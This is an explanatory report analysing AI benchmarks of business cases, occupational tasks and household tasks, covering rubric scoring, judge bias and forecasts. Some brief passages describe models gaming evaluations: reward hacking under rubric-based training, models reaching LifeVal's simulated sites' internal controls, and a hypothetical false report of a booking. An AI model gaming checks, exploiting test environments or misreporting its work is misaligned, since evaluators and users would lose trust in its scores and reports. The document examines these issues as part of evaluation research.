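BusinessCaseBench tests work that WorkBench's program can't grade, such as advising whether a company should enter a new market. It has 615 questions from 238 business school cases. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) gave the questions to four OpenAI models released over about two years, and the average score rose from 63.9% to 87.2%.

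A business school case describes a decision facing a manager at a real or fictional organization, and students have to argue for a course of action. One question is whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who clashes with its collaborative culture. Another requires valuing a luxury carmaker at its public offering. The questions cover eighteen disciplines unevenly, with 110 on strategy and one on social enterprise. They are harder than most office tasks, but they resemble a common use of ChatGPT, since making decisions is the largest category of Americans' work requests to it. The test is tidier than real work because the model receives the whole case in one prompt.

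### From a case to a score

Publishers give instructors a written solution to each case. Patel and colleagues used language models to help extract questions and reference solutions from these documents, then reviewed the results by hand. They turned each solution into a rubric with about 14 items on average, each scored 1 or 0 and weighted equally.

Licences forbid reprinting the real cases, so the paper shows the format with a made-up one. Acme Corp, an American manufacturer, is considering entering the European market, and the question asks for an analysis of its position and a recommendation. The solution puts the market at about €11 billion and mentions three established competitors. The rubric includes these five points:

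- the correct size of the European market
- the threat from established competitors
- what it would take to break even
- the risk of falling foul of European product rules
- a clear recommendation to enter in 2024 or to wait

If these five points are the whole rubric, a model's answer that misses only the product rules scores 4 out of 5, or 80%, with partial credit. Patel and colleagues also report the share of complete answers, those that earn every point, and this answer fails on that measure. An answer that misses only the recommendation would get the same two results, although Acme's managers would find it much less useful.

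### Partial credit and complete answers

The two measures can give very different pictures of the same models. Here three invented models each answer ten questions with five-point rubrics.

| Invented model | Points earned | Partial credit | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 on every question | 60% | 0% |
| B | 4 on every question | 80% | 0% |
| C | 5 on eight questions, 0 on two | 80% | 80% |

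B is clearly better than A, but the share of complete answers doesn't show it. B and C get the same partial credit, but C's answers are usually ready to use, while all of B's are missing something that someone needs to add.

The real results show large gains on both measures. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which estimate how much each score could vary with a different set of similar questions.

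| Model | Released | Partial credit | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 63.9% (62.0–65.9) | 13.2% (10.7–15.8) |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 80.7% (78.8–82.4) | 32.4% (28.6–35.9) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 84.9% (82.8–86.8) | 46.5% (42.4–50.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 87.2% (85.8–88.7) | 47.6% (43.9–51.4) |

The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they are calculated as if all 615 questions were independent, but questions from the same case tend to be similarly hard.

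These dates span 28 months. But the researchers requested the oldest model by the name gpt-4-turbo, which normally gives an updated version from April 2024. If they received that version, the span is 23 months.

From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score with partial credit rose by only 4.2 percentage points, but the share of complete answers rose by 14.1 points, because GPT-5 often supplied the last one or two missing items. GPT-5.4 added little on either measure, and its intervals overlap with GPT-5's.

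Incomplete answers improved too. GPT-5.4's average score was 87.2%, and 47.6% of its answers earned full marks, so the rest must have averaged about 76%. The same calculation gives 58% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.4's typical incomplete answer is therefore a fairly good draft, but a user would still have to work out what is missing.

All four models had the same questions, prompt and judge, and none had tools. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 reasoned through each problem before answering, at roughly medium effort, which GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 can't do. But 16.8 of the 23.3 points gained came between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, so reasoning can't explain most of the gain.

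A score of 87% is harder to judge, because the study has no scores from students. In *AI versus the MBA*, Hosanagar doubts that students at top business schools would produce many more complete answers than the models. Scores also depend on how demanding the rubrics are. GPT-5 scores only 65.9% on *ProfBench* (2025), which tests scientific and business tasks with rubrics written by professionals.

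Newer and larger models don't always score higher on BusinessCaseBench. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 88.0% with partial credit and gave complete answers to 50.9% of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from February, scored 88.4% and 49.6% on the same measures. Patel and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's emphasis on software engineering in Fable 5 may not have helped with business analysis. Scores may also be close to the benchmark's ceiling. Taking the best of three leading models' answers to each question gives 92.8%, so scores can still rise a little, but an answer better than the instructor's solution can't get extra points.

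### Gains by subject and type of question

With partial credit, scores rose 31.7 points in economics, 28.8 in accounting and 28.7 in finance. Across the other fifteen disciplines, the average gain per question was about 21 points. Scores rose by 10 points or more in all twelve disciplines with at least 15 questions.

Questions with calculations gained more than the rest (29.0 points, compared with 20.8), partly because older models were bad at arithmetic and had more room to improve. But better arithmetic doesn't explain all of the improvement, because for complete answers, questions without calculations gained more (36.2 points, compared with 30.4).

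A model can have a high average score and still leave many questions incompletely answered. GPT-5.4 earned 91.1% of the points on strategy questions but fully answered only 44.5% of them. It fully answered 29.0% of the questions on operations and service management.

### How a model judge works

Patel and colleagues tested seven models in all, which required more than 58,000 decisions about whether an answer had earned a point. The judge, a small, fast Google model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the question, the answer, the rubric, the instructor's solution and a summary of the case. It wrote out its reasoning on each point, then gave a total.

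Researchers have used models this way since at least 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites that result but warns that high agreement can hide differences in the scores themselves. For example, a judge might rank answers in the right order but score all of them too high.

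The instructor's solution probably makes the judge much more reliable. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, gave models different amounts of guidance for grading answers to Taiwanese exam questions. Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference if the judges still had the official answer. Removing both raised scores by 7.4 percentage points and made the judges agree less. With full guidance, small, cheap judges gave much the same scores as the most expensive ones. However, no person graded these answers, so the judges could all have made the same mistakes.

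Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't penalize false or unsupported statements outside the rubric. The answer about Acme could include an invented fourth competitor and still get full marks. The judge receives only a summary of the case, so it might be unable to detect the invention.

### Position, self-preference and length

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several common biases in model judges, some of which people share. When they compare two answers, model judges tend to choose the one they see first. They also tend to favour longer answers, answers from their own family of models, and confident statements, even wrong ones.

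Position bias between answers can't affect BusinessCaseBench because the judge grades one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found a related bias, in which the order of a list of possible scores can affect which score a judge picks. This bias is probably smaller when each point is scored only 0 or 1.

Self-preference is harder to avoid. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". When an answer failed to follow an instruction, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly award it the point if they had written the answer themselves. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. The bias was milder when judges graded with a rubric than when they compared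 two answers side by side.

This bias probably has little effect on the two-year gain, because the judge is a Google model and all four models are OpenAI's. It matters more for comparisons between companies, so Patel and colleagues had small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each grade one leading model from each company. All three judges produced the same overall ranking, though they agreed on the full ranking for only 35% of individual questions.

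The researchers also report almost perfect correlations between the judges' average scores. But a correlation doesn't show whether judges agree on the size of the gaps between models. If one judge gave three models 80%, 86% and 88%, and another gave them 60%, 72% and 76%, the correlation would be perfect, even though the second judge's gaps are twice as large. The researchers also left the three older OpenAI models out of this check, so the 23-point gain is based on a single judge's scores.

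### Three graders and ten answers

To compare the judge with people, Patel and colleagues recruited three annotators experienced in business school grading. Each annotator first checked the question and the instructor's solution, then wrote a rubric without seeing the model's answer or the automatic rubric. They graded the answer with their own rubric and only then saw the automatic rubric and score. The results cover ten answers that all three annotators graded.

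| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between human and automatic scores | 0.54 |
| Human and automatic scores within 10 percentage points | 40% |
| Two annotators' scores within 10 percentage points | 46.7% |
| Average leniency of the automatic judge | 6.4 points |
| Automatic rubrics rated acceptable or mainly acceptable | 100% |
| Automatic scores rated acceptable or mainly acceptable | 96% |
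| Automatic score preferred to the annotator's own, or rated equal | 74% |

A rank correlation of 1 means that people and the judge ranked the answers in the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The result of 0.54 is moderate and very uncertain. If each of the ten answers counts once, the true figure could plausibly be from about zero to almost 0.9.

The judge disagreed with the human annotators only slightly more often than the annotators disagreed with each other. That is reassuring about the judge, but it also shows that even people can't measure the quality of this kind of work precisely. The annotators' scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

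If the judge is about 6 points too lenient with every model, GPT-5.4's score is too high but its gain over GPT-4 Turbo is unaffected. If the judge is more lenient with fluent recent models, part of that gain isn't real. The study doesn't report leniency separately for old and new models, and ten answers would be too few to show whether it differs.

Small grading errors matter more when counting complete answers. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of points, an answer that deserves all 14 points on its rubric would get full marks only 75% of the time (0.98¹⁴). Even a perfect model may therefore score well below 100% on this measure. Experienced case graders could estimate this limit by marking a few hundred answers, as other benchmarks do on a larger scale.

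### If newer models write longer answers

A longer answer has more chances to mention each point on a rubric. The prompt in BusinessCaseBench encourages length by asking for a thorough answer with full reasoning. The study's most important gap is that Patel and colleagues don't report how long the answers were or test whether length affected the scores.

Longer answers can raise a model's rubric score even when the model is no more capable. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told two models to answer concisely, normally or in detail. The typical answer from one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grew from about 500 characters to 1,900. Both models' rubric scores rose with length.

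Some researchers now adjust rubric scores for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a correction to HealthBench Professional, a version of the medical benchmark:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - c\,(\text{length in characters} - 2000)$$

On a score scale of 0 to 1, *c* is 0.0000294, so the correction subtracts about 3 percentage points for each extra 1,000 characters. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 by 67.9% to 62.4% before the correction but trails it by 57.8% to 59.1% afterwards.

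If the same rate applied to business cases, GPT-5.4's answers would have to be about 7,900 characters (roughly 1,300 words) longer than GPT-4 Turbo's to explain the whole gain. At the steeper rate the KMed report uses for HealthBench Hard, another version of the benchmark, 3,000 characters (about 500 words) would be enough, and a difference of that size seems quite possible between two models more than a year apart. These rates come from medical questions, so they can't show how much of the gain on business cases is due to length, but they suggest the share could be large.

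Lin's exam experiment suggests the opposite. Longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, but Claude Sonnet 5 wrote answers 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and scored no better on average. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded the points an answer covered, not its length. The test had only 24 questions, and even the longer answers averaged about 520 characters, far shorter than a typical business analysis.

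Judges also differ in how they treat padding. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including one labelled Flash, tended to prefer answers with added filler, while Claude slightly preferred the versions without it. Human graders may favour length at least as much. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), essay length correlated more strongly with people's scores (0.71) than with a model's (0.39), although longer essays may also have been better.

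As with Arena's votes, a gain from longer answers could be real if the extra material is useful. But a model could earn the point about product rules by listing twenty risks and leaving Acme's managers to find the one that matters. Training a model against rubrics can encourage this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that judges preferred the trained model to the original when they had a rubric, but preferred the original when they didn't.

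A simple way to separate the two would be to rerun all four models with a limit of, say, 600 words. GPT-5.4 would then have to select which points to include, as an analyst does when writing for a busy manager.

### Licensed cases and contamination

Business school cases are less likely to be in the models' training data than WorkBench's tasks, which have been public since 2024. Publishers sell the cases under licence and, according to Hosanagar, give the solutions only to verified instructors. The researchers also used the models under terms that forbid companies to keep the text.

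To check for leaks, Patel and colleagues searched five large public collections of training text for three strings of five to ten tokens from each case and each solution. They found no matches. This doesn't rule out leaks, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, which may include other sources. Like developers' own filters, an exact search also misses reworded copies, such as a student's summary of a case. It is also a little surprising that such short strings produced no chance matches in collections this large.

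Models may also know about a real company from news and financial reports. The clearest sign is in finance, where three leading models averaged 85.9% on questions about real firms and 70.9% on questions about fictional ones. Most other disciplines showed no such advantage. Over the two-year series, scores rose 23.4 points on questions about real firms and 23.0 points on questions about fictional ones, so better knowledge of real companies is unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

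The comparison can't rule out leaked solutions, because they would help with both kinds of case. It also can't show how much newer models were trained on similar work. Hosanagar writes that AI companies spend heavily on examples of what consultants, bankers and marketers do, and he attributes much of the gain to this spending. A model trained on such examples may really be better at analysing a business, but its score could overstate its progress on office work that developers haven't paid to collect examples of.

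## Thousands of job tasks judged by people who do the work

AI companies can pay for examples of consultants' and bankers' work, but doing the same for every job would be hard. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on 6,648 written tasks from nearly the full range of US occupations. People with experience in each job gave more than 60,000 ratings of the models' answers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, leading models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

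That period is about 15 months, well under two years. The team works at MIT FutureTech, a research group on the economics of AI. The team published a first version in March 2026, with about 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings, and the larger one in July.

### From job descriptions to test questions

The tasks come from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, which lists 18,786 tasks. Many are physical, so the team had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only model could save on each. The team kept the 11,768 tasks where the estimated saving was at least 10%.

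GPT-5 then turned each task into six scenarios of up to about 150 words, with all the facts needed for an answer. It checked that each scenario required only text, left out nothing essential and represented a meaningful part of the original task. The team dropped 232 tasks whose scenarios failed these checks too often. The July version covers a little over half of the remaining tasks.

In one scenario, a restaurant's till has broken and a waiter has to write three bills for a table of five, with half-price starters, a gift card and different taxes on food and alcohol. A worker estimated that this would take about 5 minutes. In another, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme for a factory with a budget of $150,000. A worker expected the design to take a week. Most of the tasks take between one and ten hours.

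All the models got the same instructions, default settings and a limit of 700 words. The limit makes it harder for a new model to gain points just by writing more, which is a possible problem with the business cases. The models should not have seen the scenarios in training, because GPT-5 wrote them and none of the models tested is newer than GPT-5. But GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and it may have written scenarios that suit models like itself, which would raise the newest models' scores by an unknown amount.

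The screening also means that a 60% success rate doesn't apply to all work. It excluded more than a third of O*NET's tasks from the rating because GPT-4 had classified them as tasks where a model would be of little help.

### What "minimally sufficient" means

The team recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Raters had to live in the US and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater chose a task from their own job, confirmed that the scenario was realistic, and scored answers from five models by how a manager would see them. For the March version, the team threw out about a third of the data for reasons such as failed attention checks and contradictory answers.

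| Score | Meaning | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Needs editing, or has to be redone | 40.0% |
| 7 | Usable without edits, meets the minimum requirements | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

Sixty percent of the answers scored 7 or more, which counts as minimally sufficient. About half (49.7%) were at least as good as an average worker's. These shares cover all 41 models, including small and old ones. Some of the answers that scored lower are still useful, since a score of 4 to 6 means the answer helps but needs editing.

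The sample answers show how the standard works. In the restaurant scenario, the bad answer put $6 on each of two bills for half a plate of calamari, when the whole plate cost $6 at the happy-hour price. With tax, each of those bills was $3.24 too high. A hotel manager's scenario required a weekend rota within 760 working hours. The bad answer stated that its rota met the limit but gave no total, while the good one listed every shift and correctly added up the hours to 514.

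A third scenario asked for a training session on new office software, with a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The bad answer had little more than headings for the guide and quiz. The answer chosen as a good example didn't contain them either, and only told the trainer to send out links to them. That may be enough for someone who wanted an outline, but someone running the session the next morning would still have to make both.

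Only one person rated each set of five answers, so the scores don't show how often two experienced workers would agree. Random disagreement matters little in an average over thousands of tasks. A shared tendency to rate generously would matter more, and the team had no human-written answers rated the same way to show how high a competent worker scores.

### The gain from 2024 to 2025

As the success rate rose from 60% to just over 70%, failures fell by about a quarter, from 40 per hundred tasks to just under 30. Mertens and colleagues found similar gains across tasks of five minutes to 24 hours, with success rates rising by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

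Mertens and colleagues use "frontier" for a group of leading models in each quarter, not just the best one. The group for the second quarter of 2024 consists of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Alibaba's Qwen 2. It leaves out GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May. The study also doesn't include o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best-known models of late 2024. The rise would probably have been smaller if the study had used stronger models from 2024. The later groups also contain some weaker models, such as GPT-5 mini, so it is hard to say how much the best model improved.

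Newer models also did better at the higher quality levels. The March version gives fitted curves for all 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and all 25 from 2025. Readers can use these curves to calculate each model's success rate on a typical task of two and a half hours.

| Quality of the answer | Models from 2023–24 | Models from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient or better | 56% | 63% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 44% | 53% |
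| Better than an average worker's | 21% | 29% |

The gains are between 7 and 9 points at every level. The top level improved most in proportion, since the share of answers that beat an average worker's rose by about a third. Large models do better than small ones, so model size could explain part of the newer models' advantage. But when the team adjusted for size, about four-fifths of the advantage in giving minimally sufficient answers remained.

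The order of the answers may also have caused errors. Raters for about three-quarters of the March data saw the five answers in a fixed order, and the team began shuffling them only in February 2026. The team found that the order made little difference to the effect of task length, but it did not check the comparison of old and new models, which would be affected if the old ones usually appeared in the same place.

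The study has no data on models released after August 2025. The July version more than tripled the number of ratings but covers the same 41 models. The study therefore can't show whether Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which Willison thought brought a jump in programming ability at the end of 2025, brought a similar jump in ordinary office work.

### Differences between occupations

In the July version, success ranged from 49.8% on legal tasks to 69.0% on tasks from installation, maintenance and repair. The second figure covers the paperwork and advice in those jobs, not the repairs. The March version gives these figures for some of the groups closest to office work.

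| Group of occupations (March version) | Ratings | Minimally sufficient or better |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 1,865 | 63.2% |
| Sales | 855 | 62.6% |
| Education and libraries | 1,615 | 60.4% |
| Business and finance | 1,475 | 56.7% |
| Computing and mathematics | 1,955 | 55.9% |
| Management | 1,920 | 52.7% |
| Legal | 250 | 46.8% |

Models scored above average on clerical work and below average on computing, even though AI developers put so much effort into programming. The tasks were not equally hard, however, and programmers may be stricter judges than receptionists.

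The more extreme results may be unreliable. The score for repair work was 72.5% in March, based on only 24 scenarios. As more ratings came in, the scores for repair and legal work both moved towards the average.

The range of success rates doesn't show that AI is advancing at different speeds in different occupations, although Murray takes it as a sign of this in *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school. AI could be improving faster in a group with a low success rate than in the others. Comparing the speeds would require separate results for old and new models in each group.

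### Short tasks and long ones

Mertens and colleagues were especially interested in whether progress comes gradually or in sudden jumps. To find out, they fitted a curve that relates a model's chance of success to *T*, the time a person would need for the task. With *T* in minutes, the July curve for all models is

$$\text{log-odds of success} = 1.02 - 0.27 \log_{10} T$$

The second number is the slope. When a task takes ten times as long, log₁₀ *T* rises by 1 and the log-odds of success fall by 0.27. From a success rate of 60%, that is a drop of only 6.6 percentage points, so the curve is nearly flat.

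Suppose a new model can handle tasks ten times as long as its predecessor could, with the same chance of success. The next table shows what happens with the July curve and with a much steeper invented curve, with a slope of −4.

| Time a person needs | July curve, old model | July curve, new model | Steep curve, old model | Steep curve, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 75% | 98% | nearly 100% |
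| 1 hour | 63% | 69% | 50% | 98% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 63% | 2% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 57% | nearly 0% | 2% |

With the steep curve, someone whose tasks take about ten hours would find the old model useless and the new one successful half the time. Another improvement of the same size would raise the success rate to 98%. People whose tasks take a few minutes or a hundred hours would notice little change. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a crashing wave. They call the pattern in the July curve a rising tide, because everyone's success rate rises by 6 or 7 percentage points.

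They found a rising tide nearly everywhere. The curves for old and new models had almost the same slope, and the newer one was higher throughout. In about half of the occupational groups, success fell significantly as tasks got longer, but the steepest of these slopes was only −0.39. In the other half, the team couldn't detect any effect of length. The March version had one clear exception, personal care, with a slope of −0.93, but no slope that steep was statistically significant in July.

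METR, an organization that tests what AI agents can do, had found a much steeper curve for programming and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues put its slope at −1.08, meaning that a success rate of 60% would fall to 34% when a task takes ten times as long. They suggest that the kind of task explains much of the difference. One wrong line may stop a program from running, but a training plan may still be usable if one paragraph is weak.

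The flat curve also makes one of the team's statistics sound more dramatic than it is. They calculate that the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in nine months, but in the table a tenfold increase corresponds to a gain of only 6 or 7 points in the success rate. The team therefore prefers to measure progress by the success rate itself.

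### Is the curve really so flat?

The ratings don't show success rates falling quickly as tasks get longer, perhaps because of how the study measured length. If a long task were a chain of steps that all had to succeed, an agent with a 95% chance of completing each step would finish a hundred-step task less than 1% of the time.

A person might need a week to design the leadership programme, but the model had to write only 700 words about it, the same limit as for an hour-long task. So the longer task didn't require much more error-free work from the model. A worker would spend much of that week talking to managers, comparing costs and revising drafts, which the test didn't include.

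The task lengths are also the raters' own estimates. If these are often wrong by a factor of three or more, many tasks recorded as ten hours really take three, as do some recorded as one hour. These errors make the success rates of short and long tasks look more alike than they are.

Raters may also have been more lenient with long tasks, where mistakes can be harder to spot. A waiter can see that $63.08 is the wrong total for a restaurant bill, but a leadership programme has no correct answer, and its faults might appear only months later.

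The flat curve is therefore good evidence of how well models write short answers to big and small questions, but much weaker evidence that they can carry out long projects. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which announced the March results, also mentions findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

### A complete brief and a finished answer

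Each scenario contained all the information the model needed. At work, the facts may be spread over old emails, a spreadsheet and a colleague's memory, and finding them can be most of the job. The hotel manager's scenario listed how many housekeepers had called in sick and when the clean linen would arrive. A real manager would have to find this out, and the rota might be out of date an hour later.

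The test also left out any work with files or software and any task that needs several rounds of conversation. The team asked raters to reject unrealistic scenarios, but a realistic scenario can still cover only the easy part of a job. WorkBench tests more of the rest of the job, because its agents have to find information and act on it.

Raters saw only the finished answer and didn't have to use it, so they could miss an error that would have shown up when someone tried to work from the hotel rota. They know the job, so they are better placed than Arena's voters to notice mistakes, but checking five long answers properly takes effort. An answer that a rater accepted after a quick read might not satisfy the manager paying for it.

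The team didn't tell raters that the answers came from AI. *Rising Tides*, a critical blog post about the March version, points out that many probably guessed, because Prolific is known for supplying raters to AI developers. Five similar answers to the same question would also have been a clue. Some people mark AI down and others are easily impressed by it, so guessing could have moved the scores in either direction.

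Even an accurate success rate doesn't show how much time a model saves, because someone still has to check every answer. Checking a set of restaurant bills, for example, could take nearly as long as doing the sums.

### The forecast for 2030

Mertens and colleagues predict that by 2030 leading models will complete most of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time, depending on task length. They predict answers as good as an average worker's 85% to 96% of the time, and better answers 78% to 91% of the time.

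The method adds the model's release date to the curve and extends the trend. The March version gives the full formula for leading models, in which *R* is the number of years from the start of 2023 to a model's release.

$$\text{log-odds of success} = 0.650 - 0.387 \log_{10} T + 0.369\,R$$

For a task of 90 minutes, the middle term is −0.756. The rest depends only on the date.

| Release date | *R* | Log-odds | Predicted success |
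|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2024 | 1.37 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Mid-August 2025 | 2.62 | 0.86 | 70% |
| Start of 2030 | 7.00 | 2.48 | 92% |

The log-odds of success rise by 0.369 each year, which multiplies the odds by about 1.45. The yearly gain in percentage points shrinks as the success rate nears 100%.

The forecast changed little between the two versions. In March the team predicted success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029. Extending the March formula to the start of 2030 gives 88% for a 24-hour task and 95% for a five-minute one, close to the July range. The estimated pace of improvement rose a little. The time for the failure rate to halve fell from 2.4 to 3.2 years in March to 2.2 to 2.8 years in July, and the doubling time for task length fell from 3.8 months to 2.7, partly because the new curve is flatter.

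This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend much on which workers and tasks were in the first sample. It is little evidence about whether the trend will last, because both versions use the same models and extend about 15 months of progress more than four years into the future. If the yearly gain in log-odds halved after August 2025, the formula would give 84% for a 90-minute task at the start of 2030. If the gain doubled, it would give 98%, and models would fail about a tenth as often as in the slower case.

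Mertens and colleagues call their forecast an upper bound because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the recent rate, and improvements in training methods may slow. The forecast is an upper bound only if progress doesn't speed up, and the study has no data from 2026 to show whether it has.

The formula also assumes that the success rate can approach 100%. If 5% of the scenarios were so unclear, or their raters so strict, that no answer could get a 7, the success rate could never pass 95%, however good the models became. Rating answers written by experienced workers would show where the real limit is. The prediction for better-than-average answers relies most on the trend continuing, because only 27% of the answers in the study reached that level.

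Even if the forecast is right, firms won't necessarily have handed over 90% of this work. Mertens told Murray that the success rates don't show what share of tasks AI can or should take over today, partly because real workplaces rarely supply all the information a task needs. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, writes that firms will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, not just when it has been shown to do the job. For a small business, connecting a model to its records and checking the results could cost more than the hour and a half saved is worth.

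## OpenAI's test of household tasks

The workers in the MIT study judged written answers. Finding a kindergarten or claiming a benefit also requires using websites and email, and the right result depends on the family. In November 2026 OpenAI published LifeVal, a benchmark of 169 household tasks of this kind. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 80.6%.

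That is a large gain in just under nine months, though most of it came in the first three. The five models compared are also all OpenAI's, and the company used the test to guide their development.

### What people would pay for

OpenAI began choosing tasks by looking at surveys of how people spend their time, one of Americans and one that combines data from 25 countries (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, *LifeVal*, 2026). But the time an activity takes is a poor guide to the value of an assistant's help with it. People spend many hours asleep, which an assistant can't do for them, while a tax return takes little time but can matter a great deal. So OpenAI asked Americans to imagine a perfect digital assistant and name the most they would have paid in 2025 for its help with each activity.

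PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), a Korean forum post that extracted the data behind OpenAI's charts, repeats the announcement's figure of 3,995 people for this survey. Yang and colleagues give 3,837 and kept only 1,826 people's answers. The rest failed at least one of five checks on whether they were paying attention and understood what the assistant could do. Each person valued at most 30 activities, so the average activity got no more than about 370 answers.

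The answers add up to about $6,400 a year per person, or $1.7 trillion for the whole US. People would probably pay much less than that in total, because they valued help with each activity separately, from an assistant that never makes mistakes. Adding up the answers also gives a higher total to any part of life that the surveys split into many activities. That may be why the total is higher for help with volunteering ($100 billion) than for help with shopping ($81 billion).

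OpenAI used these values to decide how many tasks to collect on each subject. It planned 702 tasks in 148 categories, but the published scores cover only 169, which all count equally. Yang and colleagues don't show how the 169 are divided, so the mix may differ from what people said they would pay for.

### From a request to a score

In one task, described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！* (2026), a parent wants a full-time nanny for a daughter and asks the model to pick three candidates from the applications. The candidates must know first aid and CPR, not smoke, and fit a budget of $25 to $30 an hour.

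The person who writes a task must have done it several times in real life and seen how the results turned out over more than a year. Along with the request, the writer supplies their ChatGPT conversations (except any they archived or deleted), the memories ChatGPT has stored about them, relevant files, and notes on any other context the model needs. Writers replace identifying details with invented ones.

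The model works on simulated websites and apps, where it can fill in forms and send messages without affecting real people. It can also search a stored copy of the web. The simulation starts with whatever the task requires, such as an email with medical results already in the inbox. The model has up to eight hours.

GPT-5.6 then grades the result. It receives the request, the relevant personal material, the tested model's final answer, any files the model made and a record of what changed in the simulation. It awards points using the task writer's rubric and gives credit only for actions the model completed. If the model reports booking an interview but the calendar is empty, it gets no points for the booking. A second grader, also GPT-5.6, looks for cheating. A model can sometimes reach a simulated website's internal controls, which a real site would be unlikely to leave open. Any attempt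 in which a model does this scores zero.

OpenAI hasn't published the full rubrics, but an invented one for the nanny task shows how the scoring works. Suppose it gives two points for naming three candidates and two for each of four requirements: first aid and CPR, not smoking, the rate of pay, and being free on Thursday evenings. The parent works late on Thursdays but mentioned this only in an old conversation. A model that misses only the Thursday requirement scores 8 out of 10, or 80%, but the parent may have to start the search again.

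OpenAI runs each task several times, averages the scores, and then averages across the 169 tasks. Astra's 80.6% is therefore an average share of the available points, and PyTorchKR warns against reading it as the share of tasks completed. The share of tasks completed in full could be much lower, as on BusinessCaseBench, but Yang and colleagues don't report it.

OpenAI did publish scores for a few examples, including 93.1% for choosing a kindergarten after a move, 98.0% for organizing volunteers before a flood and 90.4% for planning the meals of a parent with diabetes (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*). All three are well above Astra's average, so they make the test look easier for the models than it was.

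### Five scores in nine months

PyTorchKR gives the release dates and scores from OpenAI's chart. The last column converts each gain to log-odds, which is only a rough guide here because the scores are shares of points, not success rates.

| Model | Released | Score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 49.3% | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 73.0% | 23.8 | 1.02 |
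| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 77.4% | 4.4 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 80.0% | 2.5 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 80.6% | 0.6 | 0.04 |

About three-quarters of the total gain came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If OpenAI had started the series with GPT-5.4, the gain would have been less than 8 points in six months.

GPT-5.2 may have been an unusually weak starting point. It was the only one of the five models that ran out of tokens before giving an answer, and fixing that alone could raise the score without improving the model's judgement. Yang and colleagues attribute the later models' higher scores to training in the use of computers, browsers and connectors, which link a model to services such as email. The choice of tasks may also have lowered GPT-5.2's score. Reviewers checked that each task was hard enough, and if they did this by seeing whether the models of the time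 failed, GPT-5.2 would score lower on these tasks than on household tasks in general.

### Why the steps got smaller

The pace of improvement fell from nearly 9 points a month to about a third of a point. Uneven gaps between releases can't fully explain the slowdown, because these are monthly rates. Scores also usually flatten as they approach 100%, but that can't fully explain it either, because the gains shrink on the log-odds scale as well.

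The last step, between GPT-5.6 and Astra, is too small to mean much. Suppose the difference between the two models typically varies by 20 points from one task to the next. With 169 tasks, the average difference would be uncertain by about 1.5 points (20/√169), more than twice the measured gap. Yang and colleagues calculated the error bars on OpenAI's charts by resampling the attempts at each task, so the bars show how much a score might change if a model repeated the same tasks, but not how much it might change with 169 different ones.

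Faulty tasks could also limit the scores. A rubric for a personal request can easily require something that the model could not have known. If 15% of the points were impossible to earn, GPT-5.6 would already have earned 94% of the rest. OpenAI gives no score for people doing the same tasks, so it is unclear how well a careful human assistant would do.

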